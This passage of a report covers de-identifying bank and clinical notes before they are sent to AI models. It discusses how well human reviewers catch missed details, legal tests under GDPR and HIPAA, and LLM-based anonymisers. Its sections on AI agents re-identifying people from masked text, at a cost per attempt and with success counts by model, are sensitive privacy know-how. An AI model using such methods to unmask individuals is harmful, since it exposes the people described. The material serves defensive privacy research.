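Neamatullah, Douglass and colleagues (2008), in *Automated de-identification of free-text medical records*, had three clinicians separately mark the personal details in 2,434 nursing notes. The researchers then ran software over the notes to look for missed details, and a fourth clinician settled the disagreements. The table shows what share of the 1,779 details the clinicians found, counting a detail as found if anyone in the group marked it.

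| Readers | Average recall | Range |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.81 | 0.63 to 0.94 |
| Two | 0.94 | 0.89 to 0.98 |
| Three | 0.98 | 0.98 to 0.99 |

The least accurate reader missed more than a third of the details. Adding a second reader greatly reduced the share missed, to 6 per cent. If each reader missed 19 per cent independently, both would miss only about 3.6 per cent (0.19 × 0.19), so some details are presumably hard for everyone to spot. Nursing notes are full of abbreviations and misspellings, and the researchers had deliberately made 99 of the notes harder by adding names and confusing phrases such as "Wilson's disease".

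Clinicians did better in *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification*, where one annotator's markings covered about 99 per cent of another's. Every disagreement arose because one of them overlooked a word. Annotators can agree on nearly every word and still miss many identifying ones, because most words in a record are obviously not personal. In *Protected Health Information filter (Philter)*, two annotators agreed on more than 99.99 per cent of words, yet the second found an average of 39 more identifying words per 500 notes.

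Even a mediocre reader can help, since the reader only has to find what the software missed. Without a reader, about 45 per cent of the 40-detail files would leave the bank fully masked. If one reader then finds 81 per cent of the leftovers, each detail has a 0.02 × 0.19 = 0.0038 chance of getting past both, and the share of fully masked files rises to

(1 − 0.0038)^40 ≈ 0.86

With two readers, who together find 94 per cent, it rises to about 0.95. These figures assume that people find the remaining details as easily as other details. They might find some more easily, such as a name in lower case, and others less easily, such as a misspelt name.

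Neamatullah and colleagues also had 14 people search 1,836 notes that software had already masked, and offered a cash reward to whoever found the most remaining personal details. The readers found 90 misses, from which the researchers estimated the software's recall at 0.943. But each note seems to have had only one reader. If those readers were no better than the average clinician, they would have found 81 per cent of the misses, and the true number would be about 111. Recall figures for masking software usually depend on what human readers find, so they can be too high.

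### Real names among false ones

The software in that test replaced names with tags, so any ordinary name left in a note stood out. Missed details are much harder to spot when the software uses surrogates, which are realistic false values. In an experiment cited by *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers*, four readers searched 200 clinical documents for real details that the software had missed and left among surrogates. On average, they found 27 per cent of the real details and 23 per cent of the patients' names. Only 37 per cent of the items they picked were real. The two readers who worked at the institution that supplied the documents found 32 per cent of the real details, and the two outsiders found 22 per cent.

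This helps protect the real names from a thief, but it also means the bank's own checker would overlook about three-quarters of them. The bank can avoid this problem by giving its checker a copy with placeholders and sending the model provider the copy with surrogates. If the software makes both copies from the same list of detected details, any name it missed will appear in both.

### Following the software's suggestions

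Reviewers can also read the unmasked text with the software's proposed maskings highlighted, and accept or reject each one. This could save time, but reviewers may trust the highlights and stop reading the rest.

South, Mowery and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluating the effects of machine pre-annotation and an interactive annotation interface*, tested this with seven reviewers and 1,535 sample medical documents. Each reviewer marked about half of their documents from scratch and the rest with suggestions from software. The software had worked well on the veterans' records its developers trained it on, but on these documents its recall was only 0.20 and most of its suggestions were wrong.

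| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Precision (share of markings that were right) | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Seconds per marking | 13.7 | 13.6 |

The reviewers clearly kept reading, because their recall did not fall towards the software's. The drop in precision suggests that they accepted some of the software's false alarms. The suggestions saved no time, and South and colleagues suspect that deleting the wrong ones took as much time as the right ones saved. These scores also cover medical terms that contain names, which the reviewers had to mark separately, so they do not purely measure how well people find personal details.

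Jonnagaddala, Chen and colleagues (2021) found in *The OpenDeID corpus for patient de-identification* that better suggestions did save time. Two annotators marked 2,100 Australian pathology reports, a third under each of the arrangements below. The researchers produced the suggestions with an adapted version of the program that Neamatullah and colleagues had released.

| Arrangement (700 reports each) | Total hours | First annotator's recall |
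|---|---|---|
| One marks, the other checks | 37.4 | 0.955 |
| Both mark separately, then compare | 55.2 | 0.941 |
| Software suggests, one corrects, the other checks | 27.75 | 0.944 |

The software missed roughly 15 to 18 per cent of the details that the annotators marked, so the first annotator must have added most of these by hand. Jonnagaddala and colleagues conclude that the suggestions made the work less reliable, but the low agreement scores they report for annotation with suggestions compare the software with each annotator, not the annotators with each other. The first annotator's recall was about as good with suggestions as without them. The hours do not include the time spent adapting the software.

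The checking stage looks more worrying. Without software, the second annotator took 4.5 hours to check the first one's work on 700 reports, or about 23 seconds each. The reports averaged 729 words and punctuation marks. At the 18,000 words an hour that Neamatullah and colleagues measured for clinicians, reading one would take more than two minutes. The checker probably looked mainly at what the first annotator had marked, though the two also spent 8.25 hours working together. The checker's recall was 1.00, but the researchers measured it against the final version, which the checker had helped to decide, so a detail that both annotators missed would not count against either.

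Over-reliance may be worse with today's detectors. South and colleagues warn that people may trust very precise suggestions too much. A reviewer who has accepted 50 correct suggestions in a row has little reason to look closely for personal data the software missed.

Fatigue should have a similar effect. The notes that Neamatullah and colleagues' 14 readers searched contained about one missed detail in every 3,300 words, so someone reading at the clinicians' speed would come across one every 11 minutes. Such a reader might well start to skim, though there is little evidence of this. For some kinds of detail, agreement between South and colleagues' reviewers never levelled off, which the researchers took as a sign that people were still learning, though that doesn't rule out tiredness at the end of a long day.

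Making the work less dull seems to help. In *Accelerating Clinical Text Annotation in Underrepresented Languages*, Xu, Loftsson and colleagues (2024) turned annotating French clinical notes at a Swiss hospital into a contest and gave contestants suggestions of varying quality. They report that the contest and average-quality suggestions made people faster and more accurate.

### Masking too much

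Reviewers who worry about missing a name may mask anything that could be one. In South and colleagues' training round, pooling the markings of all seven reviewers raised recall from 0.66 for one reviewer to 0.92, but lowered precision from 0.82 to 0.61.

Software makes this mistake too, as Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring*, found in 1,000 online maths lessons. The tutoring company had masked the lessons with Presidio and some rules of its own, and could not share the originals. The researchers therefore checked the masking as follows:

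1. A language model read the messages around each masked item, judged whether the item had been personal, and looked for details that the software had missed.
2. Three researchers divided the model's answers for 100 lessons between them and marked the wrong ones.
3. They rewrote the model's instructions until it corrected at least 95 per cent of the problems they had marked.
4. They ran the model on all 1,000 lessons.

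The company's software masked something in 4,648 messages, and the model judged at least some of the masking unnecessary in 3,015 of them (65 per cent). In one, the software had apparently mistaken the end of a long division answer for a driving licence number. Over 99 per cent of the messages with a supposed driving licence number were false alarms. The model also found 201 messages with details that the software had missed, mostly names. Presidio can miss a name when it is written in lower case, as in "hey olivia".

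The human check was limited because only one researcher looked at each answer, and nobody could compare the model's guesses with the original messages. The 95 per cent is the share of known problems that the new instructions fixed, not the model's accuracy on the other 900 lessons.

Zhou and colleagues then replaced the personal details with invented ones and tested several detectors on the result. Presidio found 75 per cent of the details and Gemini 3 Pro found 76 per cent, but only 25 per cent of what Presidio flagged was personal. For Gemini, that figure was 89 per cent when the researchers told it which passages were about maths. The test may favour language models, because a language model had produced most of the answer key.

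A bank's case notes contain many numbers that software can mistake for identifiers. If the software masks a sum of 48,250 pounds as [ACCOUNT_2], someone who sees only the masked text can't easily tell that the placeholder stands for money. The bank's investigator may not notice either, because the software restores the figure before they read the model's draft. The only sign of the mistake might be that the model failed to work out the average transfer.

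Reviewers may also leave harmless words masked. In *Development of an Open-Source Annotated Glaucoma Medication Dataset From Clinical Notes*, two ophthalmologists checked 480 notes that software had masked. They corrected the 10 identifying details the software had missed but left about 3,000 harmless words masked, roughly six per note.

### Why the rowing club gets through

These reviewers mostly looked for listed kinds of detail, such as names and dates, one phrase at a time. In the *Benchmarking* study, once someone pointed out a word that a clinician had overlooked, the clinicians always agreed on whether it was personal, so the job was difficult only because it required constant attention.

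There is no such agreement about "the only rowing club in a town of 8,000". A reviewer in London may see nothing wrong with it, while someone from Thornmere would recognise the treasurer at once. Each detail is harmless alone, and the details may be in different messages, so a reviewer who checks one message at a time can't combine them any better than the software can. After Wen and Li's reviewers removed the remaining direct identifiers from the invented interviews, the best models still named nearly half of the people.

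People can catch some combinations of details. One of the 10 details that the ophthalmologists corrected was the name of a clinic in a note about a patient's heart tests. They reasoned that the clinic could be identifying because the note linked it to a medical condition. But reviewers already look for clinic names. A reviewer would have to ask who the note could be about to catch the rowing club, and would need to read every message in the case to answer.

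### What review exposes

When someone reviews the whole case, one more person learns about Elena Marsh's money, and masking may not hide her identity from them. If the reviewer grew up in Thornmere, the masked text identifies her, so the review causes the exposure it was meant to prevent. A bank can reduce this risk by sending files to reviewers in another region, but they are less likely to notice that "the only rowing club" identifies her.

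Reviewers' written reports can also contain personal data. Someone who checks the masking might report, "Missed 'Ms Marsh' in paragraph two." After a few months, the bank has a list of real names that its software failed to hide, and it may want to send the list to the software's supplier to get the problem fixed. Before sending it, the bank could replace each name with an invented one of the same form, such as "Ms Finch".

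A colleague who checks the facts may add sensitive details, such as "She told the branch her husband was ill in March," which a feedback vendor would then receive. The bank therefore has to check the masking after the last person has edited or commented on the text, because an earlier check would miss later additions.

### Who may unmask

A bank can also limit how many people see real names. Suppose a quality checker reading the masked Marsh report wants to know who [PERSON_1] is. The bank could use several controls, but none is enough alone.

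| Control | How it would work in the Marsh case | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Access by role | Investigators on the case see names, and quality checkers see placeholders unless they ask | The bank gives too many people the investigator role |
| Recorded reason | The checker writes, "Need to confirm who countersigned" | People paste in the same reason every time, or put her name in it |
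| Second approval | A manager outside the case has to agree | The manager approves everything to save time |
| Time limit | The name turns back into a placeholder after a day | The checker has already copied it |
| One field at a time | The checker sees the name but not the account number | The name is enough to look up the rest |

Unmasking one field at a time works best when each field reveals little. For example, to confirm that two payments came from the same account, a reviewer may need only the last four digits of the account number, or a yes-or-no answer from the software.

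US intelligence agencies use similar controls and publish figures on them. When the National Security Agency (NSA) reports on foreigners' communications, it generally replaces Americans' names with phrases such as "a named U.S. person". Officials at other agencies have to request a name and must need it for their work, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from ODNI, the office that oversees the intelligence agencies. The name must also meet the NSA's rules for release, for instance because the intelligence makes no sense without it. Only designated NSA officials can approve a request, and they give the name only to the requester. All 18 US intelligence organisations have to document such requests, and extra approvals are required for the names of people on an incoming president's transition team.

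| Requests to unmask | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 10,693 | 12,613 | 14,174 |
| Approved, at least in part | 9,757 | 11,796 | 13,380 |
| Denied in full | 290 | 300 | 239 |
| Withdrawn | 215 | 333 | 381 |
| Undecided at the end of the year | 431 | 184 | 174 |

The 2025 figures leave out one organisation, which had not yet supplied its numbers. Officials approved, at least in part, 98 per cent of the requests they ruled on that year. This could mean that officials approve almost anything, or that people who have to give a reason seldom ask without a good one. The figures can't settle this, because they include neither the requests that the rules deterred nor any outside judgement of whether the approvals were right.

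They also don't show how many people were unmasked, since one request can cover several names. A separate count covers names the NSA released from reports based on one surveillance programme, Section 702. It rose from 12,873 in 2024 to 24,487 in 2025, but ODNI attributes the increase to a single report about foreign attempts to hack US infrastructure. The count includes companies, and Good Morning America reported, when covering the 2018 figures, that it can include the same person or company more than once.

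Unmasking requests also don't cover names that the NSA never masked, since nobody has to request a name that is already in the report. In 2023, 1,243 of the 4,028 NSA Section 702 reports that mentioned Americans named at least one of them without masking. In 2025, 2,000 of 4,043 did. A bank that counted only unmasking requests would likewise miss every draft that reached its staff with Elena Marsh's name already in it.

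## How does the law treat masked text that can be unmasked?

Staff can unmask a report because the bank keeps the mapping table. Under European privacy law, keeping the table also means that the masked text remains personal data for the bank. EU institutions disagree about whether the text is also personal data for a model provider or a feedback vendor.

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), sets three conditions for pseudonymisation:

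1. Nobody can attribute the data to a particular person without additional information.
2. The organisation keeps that information separately.
3. Technical and organisational measures stop anyone from attributing the data to a person.

The masked Marsh note arguably doesn't qualify. The bank has locked away the mapping table, but the rowing club's website is also additional information, and anyone can read it.

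The GDPR still applies to text that meets all three conditions. It treats pseudonymisation as a way to reduce risk and to meet other legal duties, such as keeping data secure. Only anonymous data, which doesn't relate to an identified or identifiable person, falls outside the law. To decide whether someone is identifiable, an organisation has to consider all the means that it or another person is "reasonably likely" to use. Relevant factors include cost, time, the available technology and how that technology is developing. An unchanged text can therefore become personal data again when search tools improve.

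### Comments sent under codes

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, applied this test to coded comments in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (*EDPS v SRB*, 2025). The EDPS supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, and the SRB is the EU agency that deals with failing banks. EU institutions have their own privacy regulation, but the courts interpret it in the same way as the GDPR where the two follow the same principles.

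In 2017 the SRB took charge of a failing Spanish bank, Banco Popular. It later invited the bank's shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. They first proved who they were, then submitted comments through an online form that gave each comment a random 33-digit code. The SRB staff who read the comments could see the codes but not the names.

In June 2019 the SRB sent 1,104 of these comments to the consulting firm Deloitte, which had carried out a valuation that some of the comments disputed. Deloitte received the codes, but the SRB kept the data that linked the codes to people. The purpose of the codes was to let the SRB prove later that it had considered every comment.

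Five complaints followed because the SRB's privacy statement had not mentioned Deloitte. The EDPS found that the SRB had broken its duty to inform people about who would receive their data. A lower court annulled that decision in 2023. The CJEU overturned that ruling on 4 September 2025 and sent the case back to the lower court.

The Court held that the comments were still personal data for the SRB, because the SRB could link them to their authors. They might not be personal data for Deloitte, but only if Deloitte could not undo the coding while it controlled the comments, and the coding also prevented it from identifying the authors by other means, such as cross-checking with other information. The Court did not decide whether these conditions were met, so the judgment does not establish that the comments were anonymous for Deloitte.

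The SRB had to name Deloitte as a recipient whether or not Deloitte could identify the people who commented. The duty to name recipients applies when an organisation collects the data, partly so that people can decide whether to hand it over, and at that point the SRB could identify everyone who commented.

The Court also held that an opinion is information about the person who expresses it. It cited an earlier case in which an examiner's comments related to both the candidate and the examiner. By the same reasoning, an investigator's correction such as "Marsh did not have the club's permission" is information about the investigator as well as Elena Marsh. If the feedback form records who wrote the comment, masking Marsh's name does not protect the investigator's data.

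### The bank, the provider and the vendor

Like the SRB, the bank can reverse the masking, so it needs a lawful reason to send the note out and must tell customers who receives their data. The GDPR lets the bank name categories of recipients, such as "companies that supply our AI tools", so a general privacy notice can meet this duty without alerting Marsh to an investigation. Her builder, Owen Pryce, may not be a customer. A separate rule covers data that an organisation gets from someone other than the person it concerns, and it has exceptions, for instance where telling the person would seriously impair the purpose of using the data.

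British law kept the GDPR's definitions when the UK left the EU. British courts can take account of *EDPS v SRB* but don't have to follow it.

Whether masked text is personal data for the provider depends on whose purposes the provider serves. The GDPR calls an organisation that decides why and how to use data a controller, and one that handles data on a controller's behalf a processor. In its draft guidelines on anonymisation, adopted on 7 July 2026, the EDPB takes the view that a processor must assess the data from the controller's perspective. It gives the example of a retailer that sends customer records to an agency for analysis. Because the retailer can identify the customers, the records are personal data for the agency too. But if a research institute receives coded patient records from a hospital and decides for itself how to use them, only the institute's own ability to identify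 the patients counts.

The table applies this to the masked Marsh note.

| Who holds the note | Whose ability to identify her counts | Is it personal data? |
|---|---|---|
| The bank | The bank's | Yes |
| A provider that only follows the bank's instructions | The bank's | Yes |
| A provider or vendor that uses the note for its own purposes | Its own, and that of anyone likely to receive the note from it | Probably, because a web search could find her |

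Oddly, this means that for a customer who is harder to find than Marsh, a vendor that uses the bank's drafts to build its own products might hold anonymous data, while a vendor that only does what the bank asks would hold personal data. Choosing the first vendor would not free the bank from its own duties. The drafts would still be personal data for the bank, and giving them to an independent company is usually harder to justify than giving them to a processor.

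The judgment does not contain the draft's rule about processors. Deloitte worked for the SRB under a contract, and the Court still accepted that the comments might not be personal data for Deloitte. Arguably, though, Deloitte was acting as an independent valuer instead of simply following instructions. The EDPB bases its rule on the purpose of the GDPR, arguing that controllers could otherwise avoid the law by outsourcing their work. This argument is reasonable, but a court could reject it.

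Processors have their own duties to keep the data secure, tell the controller about breaches and follow the rules on sending data outside the EU. If the EDPB is right, these duties apply to a model provider that handles masked notes for an EU bank, even if it has never seen a real name.

Passing masked text on can also change its legal status. The CJEU held that if a later recipient might reasonably be able to identify people, the data is personal for that transfer and for whatever the recipient does with it. Suppose a feedback vendor can't identify Marsh but sends the masked report to a freelance reviewer who lives in Thornmere and might therefore be able to. The reviewer's copy is personal data. In the EDPB's reading, the vendor's copy becomes personal data as well.

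### Could the recipient's copy be anonymous?

The EDPS had argued that coded data is personal for everyone as long as somebody holds the key. The CJEU rejected this because it would make it pointless to test which means of identification are reasonably likely to be used. It added that an organisation can't carry out duties such as informing people if it cannot work out who they are. A risk of identification doesn't count if it is insignificant in practice, for example because identifying the person is illegal or would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and work. *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach* (Chiara, 2025) interprets the judgment to mean that the same text can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another.

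Many of a bank's notes might meet this standard. If a masked note describes a warehouse worker's cash deposits, and nothing about the worker appears online, a vendor without the bank's records has almost nothing to match the note against. A British bank can also cite section 171 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which makes it a crime to knowingly or recklessly re-identify people from de-identified data without the consent of the organisation that masked it. The Act allows some defences, such as acting in the public interest.

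The main counterargument is that identification has become cheap. In the experiments with AI agents, an attempt to identify someone cost from under 50 cents to four dollars, which is hardly a disproportionate effort. The EDPB expects AI agents to reduce the cost and time further, including the time spent gathering information from several public sources. It also counts what a recipient could easily pay someone else to do, so a vendor can't rely on its own lack of re-identification expertise if it could hire a company that has it.

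A bank also cannot rely on a contract that forbids the vendor to identify anyone. The EDPB distinguishes such a clause from a legal prohibition because the parties can change or ignore the clause. A contract can add to technical measures but not replace them. A legal prohibition also carries less weight if there is evidence that people break it, that nobody enforces it, or that the gains from breaking it outweigh the risk of punishment.

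The draft sets out three criteria for testing whether data is anonymous. Data that meets all three is anonymous, and data that fails any of them needs further analysis. The Marsh note does poorly on all three.

| Criterion | What it requires | The masked Marsh note |
|---|---|---|
| No record isolation | No unique combination of details about one person | Only one person is treasurer of the only rowing club in her town |
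| No linkage | No way to connect the details with other data about the same person | The club's website lists its treasurer |
| No inference | No way to learn something specific about a person that could affect their rights or interests | A reader who finds her name learns that her bank is asking about 48,250 pounds |

In an example from the EDPB, someone can work out from a supposedly anonymous dataset that a man called Alex belongs to a rowing club. That alone may reveal something about him or support further inferences.

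Batches of notes are harder to defend than single notes. In the EDPB's view, a dataset is anonymous only if the risk is insignificant for everyone in it. If it isn't, the whole set counts as personal data unless the organisation handles the risky records separately. Suppose that only one masked note in 1,000 allows a reader to identify the customer, and that the notes are independent. The chance that a batch of 1,000 contains at least one such note is

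1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63

The EDPB doesn't count an attack that produces one right answer among many wrong ones if the attacker can only guess which is right. This exception is less helpful than it might seem, because language models' confidence ratings were a good guide to which of their identifications were correct.

Both arguments accept the Court's legal test, but they differ on how often a recipient could pass it. A bank might show that a vendor can't identify the warehouse worker, but it could not show the same for Marsh, even if it kept the mapping table secret. Unless the bank can sort its notes by how easy the customers are to identify, it would be safer to treat all the notes as personal data.

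Whether masked notes count as personal data can also change after the bank sends them to a vendor. The EDPB recommends repeating the assessment periodically. If a thief steals the mapping table and publishes it, a vendor whose copy had been anonymous may now hold personal data. The bank then has to check whether it must report the theft as a breach. The bank should also be careful how it describes the masking to customers, because the EDPB tells organisations not to call data "anonymous" or "de-identified" if people are still identifiable.

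### Rules still in draft

The guidelines on anonymisation are not final. The consultation on them ran until 30 October 2026, according to the Icelandic Data Protection Authority's *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping* (2026). Guidelines show how regulators intend to apply the law, but courts don't have to follow them.

A companion document, the EDPB's *Guidelines 01/2025 on Pseudonymisation* (2025), is an older draft, which the EDPB adopted for consultation in January 2025, before the judgment. The EDPB had also supported the EDPS in the case, warning that the lower court's approach would let organisations take personal data outside the law's scope by sending it to someone without the key. The Court did not accept that argument, so the draft needs to take account of the judgment.

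The EDPB consulted 115 participants at an online event in December 2025 to inform its work on anonymisation and pseudonymisation, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation*. The headline decisions at its November 2026 plenary concerned South Korea and data transfers within corporate groups, not pseudonymisation.

The definition of personal data may change too, because the European Commission proposed an amendment to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for an organisation that can't identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use, even if someone else can, including a later recipient of the information. The Commission would also gain the power to specify when pseudonymised data stops being personal for certain recipients.

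The first part is close to what the Court held in *EDPS v SRB*. The second seems to go further, because the Court held that data can indirectly become personal for an organisation that makes it available to others who can identify people. For example, the vendor with a reviewer in Thornmere holds a copy of the report that might be personal data under the judgment but not under the proposal.

In a joint opinion in February 2026, discussed in the National Law Review, the EDPB and the EDPS urged lawmakers not to adopt the change. They argued that it went beyond the Court's case law and would narrow the concept of personal data. Supporters can reply that companies need a clear rule, and that the judgment leaves each recipient to work out what every later recipient might be able to do.

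The change was still a proposal in July 2026, as McCann FitzGerald's *New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* notes. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must both agree before it becomes law. Until an amendment takes effect, the existing definition and the Court's reading of it apply.

### Codes in American health records

American health privacy law is more lenient towards whoever holds the key. The privacy rule under HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, applies to most hospitals, doctors and health insurers, and to their contractors. It would cover a US hospital that masked a discharge letter before sending it to a model, but not a bank's report on Elena Marsh.

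Once the hospital has properly de-identified the letter, the rule no longer restricts it, even though the hospital can still restore the patient's name. Under the GDPR, the same letter would remain personal data for the hospital.

The conditions for keeping a way back are in section 164.514(c) of title 45 of the US Code of Federal Regulations. The hospital may give a record a code for later re-identification if it meets two conditions:

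1. The code doesn't derive from information about the patient, and nobody can otherwise translate it into the patient's identity.
2. The hospital doesn't use or disclose the code for any other purpose, and doesn't disclose the mechanism for re-identification.

A numbered placeholder such as [PERSON_1] can meet the first condition, but a patient's initials can't, because they derive from the patient's name. An encrypted record number also derives from the original, which is a problem for systems that use format-preserving encryption. The hospital may still be able to use a code calculated from patient data if an expert concludes that the risk of identification is very small and the hospital keeps the key secret.

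The second condition rules out sending the mapping table to the model provider. A hospital could also accidentally break this condition by sending a feedback vendor both the restored and masked letters, since anyone with both could match the names to the placeholders.

Even with a permitted code, the rest of the text can still identify the patient. If the hospital relies on the rule's list of 18 kinds of detail instead of an expert, it has to reduce most dates to the year and remove nearly all places smaller than a state. It must also have no actual knowledge that someone could identify the patient from what is left. The US health department's guidance gives the example of a record that describes a patient as a former president of the state university. "Treasurer of the only rowing club in town" would raise the same problem.

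### Reports whose existence is secret

When a bank reports a suspected crime, US law protects the report as well as the people in it. Under section 5318(g)(2) of title 31 of the US Code, a bank and its staff, agents and contractors may not tell anyone involved in a transaction that the bank has reported it. The regulation for banks, 31 CFR 1020.320(e), is broader and prohibits a bank from disclosing a suspicious activity report (SAR), or "any information that would reveal the existence of a SAR", to almost anyone outside a short list of authorities. Wilful violations can lead to a fine of up to $250,000 and up to five years in prison.

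If Marsh's bank were American, masking would not solve this problem. Suppose it sent a feedback vendor this comment:

> The suspicious activity report on [PERSON_1] should mention the boathouse.

The comment contains no name, but it reveals that a report exists. The bank could argue that this reveals nothing important, because everyone knows that banks file such reports and the vendor can't tell whom this one concerns. That argument works only if the vendor can't identify [PERSON_1], and the regulation has no exception for masked names. A masked draft is even riskier, because it is a copy of most of the report.

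The regulation lets banks disclose the underlying facts, transactions and documents, provided that nobody involved learns of the report. A bank could therefore ask a model to summarise five transfers without saying why. But a prompt that asks for the narrative of a suspicious activity report reveals the purpose, and the style of the answer may reveal it too.

Leaving out the label may not be enough either. When the US Treasury's FinCEN issued the current rules in 2010, it said that secrecy can also cover material a bank prepares while detecting and reporting suspicious activity, whether or not it files a report. A statement that the bank has not filed a report also needs protection, because if banks could freely confirm that no report existed, a refusal to answer would reveal that one did.

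The regulation allows a bank to share a report with law enforcement, FinCEN and bank supervisors, among others, and allows some sharing within the bank's corporate group. It does not mention model providers or feedback vendors. A bank could argue that a provider helping to prepare the report is its agent or contractor, and so bound by the same secrecy. The argument is much weaker for a vendor that keeps the drafts to improve its own products. Under the EDPB's draft, by contrast, a vendor with its own purposes has a better chance of holding anonymous data than a provider acting for the bank.

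Britain's rule is narrower. Under section 333A of the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, it is an offence for someone at a bank to disclose that the bank has made a report if the disclosure is likely to prejudice an investigation. Showing a masked comment only to a distant vendor probably wouldn't prejudice one, but it might if the reviewer belonged to Marsh's rowing club.

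## Which safeguards reduce the risk, and how can they be tested?

A stranger may be able to work out whom the masked Marsh note describes, however the law classifies the note. The bank can make this harder by rewording the note, sending less of it, or changing the feedback it returns.

### Rewriting against a simulated attacker

*Language Models Are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts from what a reader could infer, rather than from a list of kinds of detail to look for. One language model acts as an attacker, guessing traits such as age, job and location and giving reasons for each guess. Another model rewrites the phrases behind those guesses, and the attacker tries again. In the Marsh note, "treasurer of the only rowing club" might become "an officer of a sports club". In a small human study (n = 50), people strongly preferred texts anonymised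 by language models.

The rewriting model has to read the original text, so a bank would need to run it on its own computers. *Look Twice before You Leap* (Duan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests the method on a model with 8 billion parameters, small enough for an ordinary graphics card. Initially, the small attacker model based guesses on clues that weren't in the text, and the rewriter cut harmless phrases in response, reducing a vivid personal story to a bland summary. The paper's system, RLAA, adds an arbitrator that grades each guess as high, medium, low or invalid and passes on only those worth acting on. If none passes, the rewriting stops. This works because small models are better at checking claims than at making them.

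The table shows how many personal traits a much larger model could still guess. The usefulness score combines a language model's ratings for readability, preserved meaning and the absence of invented facts.

| Version | Traits guessed, synthetic chats | Usefulness | Traits guessed, health posts | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 44.4% | 1.00 | 49.4% | 1.00 |
| Small model, no arbitrator | 19.5% | 0.73 | 15.9% | 0.82 |
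| Small model with arbitrator | 21.3% | 0.88 | 11.4% | 0.86 |
| Large outside model, no arbitrator | 20.6% | 0.83 | 16.6% | 0.91 |

On the synthetic chats, adding the arbitrator reduced privacy slightly but preserved much more meaning. For each point by which the small model lowered the attacker's success, it lost about 1.1 points of usefulness without the arbitrator and about 0.5 with it.

Three people checked a sample of the arbitrator's decisions and found that one small model had kept 95 per cent of the real clues and another 86 per cent. The second model therefore discarded about one real clue in seven, which may not matter much on average but would matter to Elena Marsh if the rowing club were among the discarded clues.

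### Giving the simulated attacker a search engine

These attackers guessed traits from the text alone. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, wanted to protect people from agents that search the web. Running such an agent after every rewrite would be slow and expensive, so their system, AURA, runs it once:

1. An agent with web search reads the text and lists what could identify this particular person, in addition to eight standard traits such as age, occupation and location.
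2. A model repeatedly rewrites the text to hide those traits, as in Staab and colleagues' method. AURA compares the result with the original and marks every phrase that changed.
3. AURA goes back to the original, blanks out only the marked phrases, and generates several sets of replacements.
4. One model checks each version for remaining clues and another estimates how much useful content it has lost. AURA chooses mainly on privacy and uses the loss of content to break ties.

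For the Marsh note, the agent might add "holds office in a local club" to the list, which the eight standard traits don't cover.

The researchers tested AURA on 53 of the interviews that Anthropic published. An earlier attack had linked each interview to one person or a small group, such as the co-authors of a paper. Three models with web search then tried to identify the speakers from the rewritten versions. To measure how useful the rewritten interviews remained, the researchers paired facts about each speaker's background with facts about what they said, and counted how many of 4,758 pairs a reader could still recover.

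| Method | Identified by GPT-5.1 | By GPT-5.4 mini | By Gemini 3 Flash | Fact pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26 | 40 | 27 | 95.6% |
| Short instruction to a model | 12 | 18 | 11 | 87.0% |
| Detailed instruction to a model | 24 | 33 | 23 | 96.5% |
| Staab and colleagues' method | 11 | 12 | 10 | 66.3% |
| AURA, eight standard traits only | 8 | 14 | 10 | 72.7% |
| AURA with search, GPT-4.1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 72.0% |
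| AURA with search, Qwen3.5-35B | 2 | 7 | 2 | 76.1% |
| Random word replacement, most noise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |

The improvement in privacy came from the search. When AURA used only the standard traits, it protected privacy about as well as the older method, with roughly 11 people identified per attacker. Blanking and refilling the phrases seems to have preserved more content, but the gain of 6.4 percentage points has a confidence interval from 0.1 to 12.7, so it could be negligible. The detailed instruction did worse than the short one, perhaps because it also specified what to preserve.

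Even the zeros leave some doubt. If an attack identifies nobody in n independent cases, the true rate could still, with 95 per cent confidence, be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is 5.5 per cent for 53 interviews, which is still better than Wen and Li got from simpler rewriting on other interviews.

Li and colleagues designed AURA for publishing interviews, so it doesn't restore the original phrases. But it records which phrase replaced which, and a bank could use this record as a mapping table as long as the outside model repeated the new phrases. AURA's search step is a bigger problem because it would reveal the investigation to a search company. The bank could run this step on invented cases and reuse the resulting list of risky traits, but it would miss clues specific to one customer.

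### Sending less

Answering a question about Elena Marsh's transfers doesn't require her date of birth. *PII-Bench* (Shen, Gu and colleagues, 2025) proposes masking only the details that a question doesn't need. It compares three policies on 200 descriptions of invented people, using GPT-4o to answer the questions.

| Policy | Share of details masked | Usefulness of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mask nothing | 0% | 1.00 |
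| Mask everything | 100% | 0.52 |
| Mask what the question doesn't need | 83% | 0.89 |

The middle column, like recall, counts details instead of people, so the trade-off may be less favorable than it looks. If the question is whether a treasurer may move club money, the software would keep "treasurer" and "rowing club".

Software is also poor at identifying which details a question needs. On descriptions of one person, GPT-4o scored between 0.63 and 0.72 out of 1 at picking out the relevant details, depending on its instructions, while human readers scored 0.95. The details have to be chosen before the text leaves the bank, so a local model would have to choose them, and models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored at most 0.46. The 83 per cent in the table is about what perfect choices would produce, since only 2.3 of the 13.3 details in an average text are relevant to its question. Real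 software would probably achieve a worse balance between privacy and usefulness.

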